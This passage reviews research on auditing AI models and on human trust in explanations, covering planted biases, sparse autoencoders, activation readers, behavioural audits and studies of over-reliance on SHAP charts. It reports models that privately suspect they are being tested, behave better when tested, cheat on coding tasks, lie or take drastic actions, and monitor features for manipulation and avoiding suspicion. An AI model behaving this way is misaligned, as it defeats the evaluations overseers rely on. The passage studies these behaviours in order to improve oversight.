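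Extra training can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, reexamined the same quirky models. Two of them showed the cake quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself. Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make most likely. Across 19 models, it revealed more about the quirk in those that had kept more of their original general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Although clumsy training can leave an obvious trace, it can also distort the signal that a tool relies on, so planted faults are not always easier to find than natural ones.

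For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues made 163 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each of which reliably showed one of three planted medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated each version three times. The racial bias was the easiest to identify and the age bias the hardest. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered the score for the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

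The auditors' success without white-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written explanations included the patient's race, sex or age. Biases that don't appear in these explanations are therefore harder to catch and probably more worrying. Each auditor also had the advantage of starting with ten cases in which the model had given a biased answer.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied models without planting any behavior in them. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI investigator look for odd behavior and its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program and misstated the range of a function that picks random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. The function's inputs had the misleading names `max` and `min`. When the investigator renamed them `a` and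 `b` and left the rest of the program unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. A second language model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would greatly affect how often the behavior occurred. The change had shifted that rate by at least 50 percentage points in half the cases and by no more than 15 in the rest. Some predictors could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

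None of the tools improved the predictions. In tests on Gemma with different settings, they changed the area under the ROC curve by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model and for predictors from three companies. The tools changed some predictions, but misleading output canceled out the useful hints. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

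Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the contrast with planted faults. A model that has learned to keep a secret word may have that word active internally even when the conversation doesn't mention it, so an auditor only has to look for something unrelated to the conversation. But when Gemma misread the program, the cause was visible in the prompt, and finding the word `max` active inside the model gave the predictor no new information.

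This is strong evidence against using these tools to decide which of several explanations is right, at least for behavior with a clear cause in the prompt. It is weaker evidence about other uses. The predictors could not change the prompt and rerun the model, but an auditor usually can, and a full investigation using such tests cost about $2. White-box tools matter most for questions that these tests cannot settle, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign for the harder ones, which seems right.

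Supporters often say that white-box tools are better for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Their best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' activation reader suggested that the model had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues replied by giving two older Claude models descriptions of this behavior and of three other behaviors that the activation reader had helped to explain. In at least 60% of attempts on each behavior, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses. But the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

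### What laboratories do with the tools now

Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders in its audits, but for a narrower job than searching a whole model for a hidden goal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes how researchers usually start from a conversation in which a model has already done something worrying, look up which features were active, and use those features to monitor other conversations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's report on testing Claude Mythos Preview, the features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These labels describe the kinds of text that activate a feature, so they don't by themselves prove that the model was manipulating anyone.

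The researchers call sparse autoencoders valuable but say that studying conversations with them "continues to be unwieldy". If 50 features are active at each token, a 1,000-token answer produces 50,000 readings, many of them about grammar or punctuation. They tried averaging the activations over a whole answer first, so each answer gets one short list of features. In their example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model comparing the two kinds of list preferred the averaged one as a complete description 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right answer from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones.

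Auditors now use activation readers for some of this work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces them because the output of older tools still needs expert interpretation. The company used them to audit Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview before release, partly to check whether the models suspected a test without saying so. On ten of 16 standard evaluations of Opus 4.6, the tool found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of conversations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the tool found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long.

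Laboratories publish their audit results in system cards, which are reports on how they tested a model. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic hedges most of its findings from white-box tools because nothing else can confirm them. SHAP charts, such as those a bank manager might look at, normally come without such a warning.

The main summary of behavior in these cards comes from the automated behavioral audit, a black-box test. For Mythos Preview, the audit ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, according to the summary *Automated Behavioral Audit*. By this measure, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date and Claude Mythos 5.1 a slight regression.

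Such rankings depend on which scenarios the audit includes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which brought the default list to 181 scenarios, acknowledges that absolute scores depend on a mix that is "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model lies in half of the scenarios that tempt it to lie and never otherwise. If 20 of the 181 scenarios tempt it, it will lie in 5.5% of the full list. If 60 do, it will lie in 16.6%, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing two models on the same list avoids this problem, but the model that does best overall could still have a serious fault that no scenario on the list would trigger.

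Models that recognize a test may also behave better than usual. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and added a filter for implausible details, which together roughly halved how often Claude models showed that they suspected a test. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more mundane material, so the drop does not necessarily show better behavior.

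Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, made coding tests more realistic by giving Petri's auditor model real instructions, tools and code. The score for how well the tests pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which models cheated on the tasks didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the older, less realistic tests weren't badly wrong about cheating. But even the improved tests were still fairly easy to tell from real use, so the result is no guide to behavior that a model would show only when it is sure it isn't being tested.

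## Whether better design and testing can correct misplaced trust

An organization that can't switch to a glassbox model can still try to get people to use explanations more carefully. Researchers have tested several designs on people, with mixed results. Most of the suggested changes to the charts and audits rest on calculations or single cases, and some are only proposals.

### Making people think first

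One remedy is to make people think before they see a model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change it. The second showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

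The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. It also suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. The table shows how well participants identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
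|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the study gives no reason to choose the one that makes people answer first.

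Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right three-quarters of the time, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when its suggestions were correct, which canceled out the gain when they were wrong. The change could still be worthwhile for a hospital where following a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average drop in liking and trust was small and could be due to chance, but people found the forcing designs more complex. The researchers worry that the designs mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. On the measure in the table, those people improved about as much as everyone else when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29%, compared with 9% to 26%), but they improved more when people also had to choose the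 best replacement.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings on 150 people whose chatbot was steering them toward particular choices, such as a worse hotel. A warning that appeared at the right moment cut the rate of going along with the chatbot from 71.7% to 53.7%. A warning that also required a written response had no detectable benefit over no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that requiring more effort always helps.

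Forcing people to think also takes time, and they may not put up with it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a warning that users of consumer software "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands." Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to change the decision. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that these designs still explain only the machine's decision. It proposes building tools around the hypotheses people are considering, much as Kaur and colleagues recommend.

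### Making mistakes easy to see

The alternative is to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked.

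They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. In medium mazes, estimated over-reliance was lower with the highlighted path, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. In the largest mazes, the path clearly reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but were harder to follow, and people who got them relied on wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation.

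The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by coloring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Each faced only three wrong suggestions, so the true rate may not be zero. In another study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as their theory predicts.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern in two tasks, finding the shortest route through a network and correcting short texts. Partial explanations, which left some of the thinking to the user, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

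This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch mistakes, but mistakes are harder to see in a SHAP chart than in a path through a maze. A path that crosses a wall must be wrong, whereas a bar showing that low income reduced an applicant's score can be accurate whether or not the applicant would repay the loan. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP doesn't necessarily show users whether a prediction is right. The Siemens heatmaps were closer to the maze, because workers could check the marked part. To help a loan officer in the same way, a designer probably has to show something the officer can check, such as the document an income figure came from.

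### Whether satisfaction is the right measure

Developers often judge explanation tools by asking users for their opinions. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining AI Without Code*. They added KernelSHAP, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to DashAI, a free program for training models without programming, and asked ten novices and ten experts to try the three methods.

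At least 80% of participants completed each task, and KernelSHAP was the hardest. Participants gave the explanations median ratings of 5 out of 5 for usefulness and accuracy and 4 for six other qualities, including trust. Novices tended to be more positive than experts, although the difference could be due to chance.

The study shows that people without programming skills can produce these charts, but not that they should trust them. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved confidence, but the results can't show this because every participant got explanations. The study also didn't include a planted fault or misleading chart, so novices who rated a chart as highly accurate may only have meant that it looked reasonable.

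Greater satisfaction can even accompany worse performance. In the British credit experiment, people with more information about the algorithm felt better informed but were worse at challenging its mistakes. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that easy-to-understand explanations are also likely to lead people to conclusions that the explanations don't support. This is consistent with the maze studies, because a highlighted path is easy to check as well as to read, while a short bar chart may only be easy to read. Developers still need to know whether users can tolerate a tool, but they should measure separately whether users make better decisions with it.

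### Error bars, grouped features and several methods

Explanation libraries usually draw each score as a single number, although it can change from run to run. An error bar would show how much. For a linear model with marginal SHAP values, the standard error from drawing $m$ background rows at random is

$$\text{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient and $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation. In the earlier savings example, each $1,000 added 2 points, and an applicant with $4,000 got a SHAP value of −12. If savings have a standard deviation of $8,000, then 100 background rows give a standard error of 1.6 points, and a 95% error bar runs from about −15 to −9. Suppose card debt has a score of −10 with a similar error. The lender then can't be sure which feature should come first on the list of reasons. With 1,600 rows the error bars shrink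 to a quarter of that width and no longer overlap.

Error bars would therefore help with the unstable rankings that Hwang and colleagues found, but not if the user has chosen the wrong kind of score. In the earlier example of a lender whose output always matched a protected attribute, the marginal SHAP value for that attribute is exactly zero in every run. Its error bar would have no width, which might make an auditor even more confident that the attribute doesn't matter. The bars also don't reflect the choice between all applicants and approved applicants as background data. Hwang and colleagues measured how much the rankings change, but not whether people make better decisions when they see those changes.

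Cickovic and Serafino propose giving correlated features one joint score, which fixes a different problem. The two earlier lenders with identical decisions but SHAP values of (1, 0) and (4, −3) would both get a joint score of 1, so their charts would match. But the joint score would hide whether either model uses the protected attribute. Somebody also has to decide where a group ends, since income may be correlated with savings, and savings with age, even if income and age are hardly related.

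Showing several methods side by side is already common, and it can warn users that a single chart is incomplete. But when Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, many chose a familiar method or the result that matched their intuition. Abarca and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between showing their three methods one at a time and showing them together, though with ten people in each group they could have detected only a large difference. Interactive dashboards, which offer even more views, didn't make data scientists more accurate.

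Agreement between methods can be misleading too. An auditor who relied on the three methods in DashAI would clear the lender in the example above. The partial dependence plot for the protected attribute would be flat, shuffling the attribute would not reduce accuracy, and its marginal SHAP value would be zero. The methods agree because they all change the attribute while leaving the other input alone, so they can't reveal that the two always go together.

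### Comparing people with the best possible decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. They note that a meta-analysis of 370 studies found that adding explanations to AI advice did not significantly improve people's decisions. To understand such a result, a researcher needs to know how much improvement was possible.

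They calculate this by imagining an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome. The ideal decision-maker's expected score with information $V$ is

$$R_V=E_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\,E\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the truth, $a$ is the action, and $u(a,s)$ is the score for taking action $a$ when the truth is $s$. The formula averages the scores from taking the best action for each possible piece of information $v$.

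Suppose a bank reviews 100 payments, of which 40 are fraudulent. A SHAP chart puts an unusual address at the top for 50 payments, and 35 of these are fraudulent, compared with 5 of the other 50. A reviewer using only the chart would do best to block the first 50 and approve the rest, making 35 + 45 = 80 correct decisions. Suppose also that perfect use of all the data would give 90 correct decisions, and that the bank has tested its reviewers with and without the chart.

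| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Approve everything | 60 |
| Reviewers without the chart | 70 |
| Reviewers with the chart | 73 |
| Chart alone, used perfectly | 80 |
| All the data, used perfectly | 90 |

An ordinary user study would report only the gain from 70 to 73. The other rows show that the reviewers are missing useful information in the chart, so training or a better layout might help. If perfect use of the chart alone gave only 62, its contents would be nearly useless by themselves, and it could help only by drawing attention to something else in the data. The bank should also check whether the chart adds to what reviewers already know. If they would block the same 50 payments without it, they would already get 80 right, and knowing the top feature would add nothing.

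Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a case's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Its value comes from helping real people, who can't make full use of the data. The proof assumes that the model is fixed, but an auditor trying to find out which of two models they have could use a chart to learn something that isn't in the case data.

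Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), which suggests that much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with LIME's scores. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of four kinds of explanation helped noticeably. The calculations showed that these explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgments. The researchers say their method would have predicted this failure, but they ran it after the results were known.

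They also ran a small audit to test whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Three sparse-autoencoder features contained nearly all the useful information. Yet a language model standing in for the auditor gained only 2 percentage points in accuracy when given three features and 4 points when given five. This resembles the larger auditing experiments, where investigators often had good evidence but didn't know how to use it.

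The method needs cases with known answers and an agreed score for each kind of mistake. A bank can get both for past fraud, although its staff may disagree about how many customers can be wrongly blocked to prevent one theft. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no known answers, which is a good reason to plant known faults in the model for the test.

### Trying a tool on known faults

An audit team can plant a fault in a copy of its model and see whether the explanation tool reveals it. This takes little work for a model trained on tabular data. The team can alter some ages in the data, as Kaur and colleagues did, retrain the model, and give the tool's charts to colleagues who don't know what to look for. The test then also checks whether people notice the fault when the charts show it.

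The team should also include sound models in the trial, since saliency maps marked a hospital tag even when the model ignored it. Suppose one model in ten relies on such a tag, and a tool marks the tag in 90% of those models but also in 60% of the others. A trial on faulty models alone would show the 90% detection rate but not the false alarms. Out of 100 models, the tool would mark the tag in 9 faulty ones and 54 sound ones, so a marked tag would mean only a 14% chance of a fault, up from 10% before using the tool.

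A few successes don't show that a tool is reliable, because one that finds only 55% of faults of some kind still has a 5% chance of finding five out of five. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, as they seem to be for some tools that read language models' activations. Failing a test with planted faults is therefore a good reason not to rely on a tool, but passing gives weaker grounds for trusting it.

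### Testing what a chart suggests

An organization could also require a test of the model's behavior suited to each conclusion that an auditor draws from a chart.

| Conclusion from the chart | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use sex | Shuffle that column and rerun the model | Whether other features stand in for sex |
| A higher income would have got this applicant the loan | Raise the income and rerun the model | Whether a real raise would change other features too |
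| The model treats women and men alike | Compare its decisions for both groups | Whether any difference has a good reason |

Tests like these confirmed that Lapuschkin and colleagues' model relied on the source tag, and showed Karvonen and colleagues why a language model misread a program. Such tests often require few resources. However, these are two individual successes, and neither compared audits that follow the rule with audits that don't.

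The rule would mostly prevent false conclusions. It would do little to reveal faults that don't show up in any chart, such as the bias against parents in Amsterdam's welfare model, so an auditor also needs a list of groups and situations to test regardless of what the charts show.

### Reviewing claims about a model's internals

Claims about what happens inside a language model are harder to check. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network produced the same behavior. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

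Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing such claims after publication, on a shared platform that also collects failed replications and small corrections. The platform would track which claims depend on which experiments, so readers could see what else is in doubt when one result fails. Reviewers would gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Early examples include running a method on a random network, reporting cases where it fails, and changing a model's activations instead of relying on correlations.

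In activation patching, a researcher copies one component's activation from a run on a normal prompt into a run on an altered prompt. If the original behavior returns, the component seems to matter, but the result can depend on how the researcher altered the prompt and whether they measure probabilities or the raw scores behind them. One guideline is therefore to try several kinds of altered prompt and report how much the result varies. Another is to check how often a sparse autoencoder's features stay inactive in cases that fit their labels. For example, a laboratory that monitors conversations with a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" would need to check how many known examples of manipulation the feature misses.

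Some of these checks have already proved useful. Comparison with a random network, for instance, exposed a flaw in guided backpropagation. The full review system is only a proposal, and it would take a lot of unpaid work from researchers, who get more credit for new results. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigor. In New York's hiring audits, for example, some employers met a legal requirement with test data made of random scores. The researchers advise against trusting their own review system until people have tried and refined it in practice.
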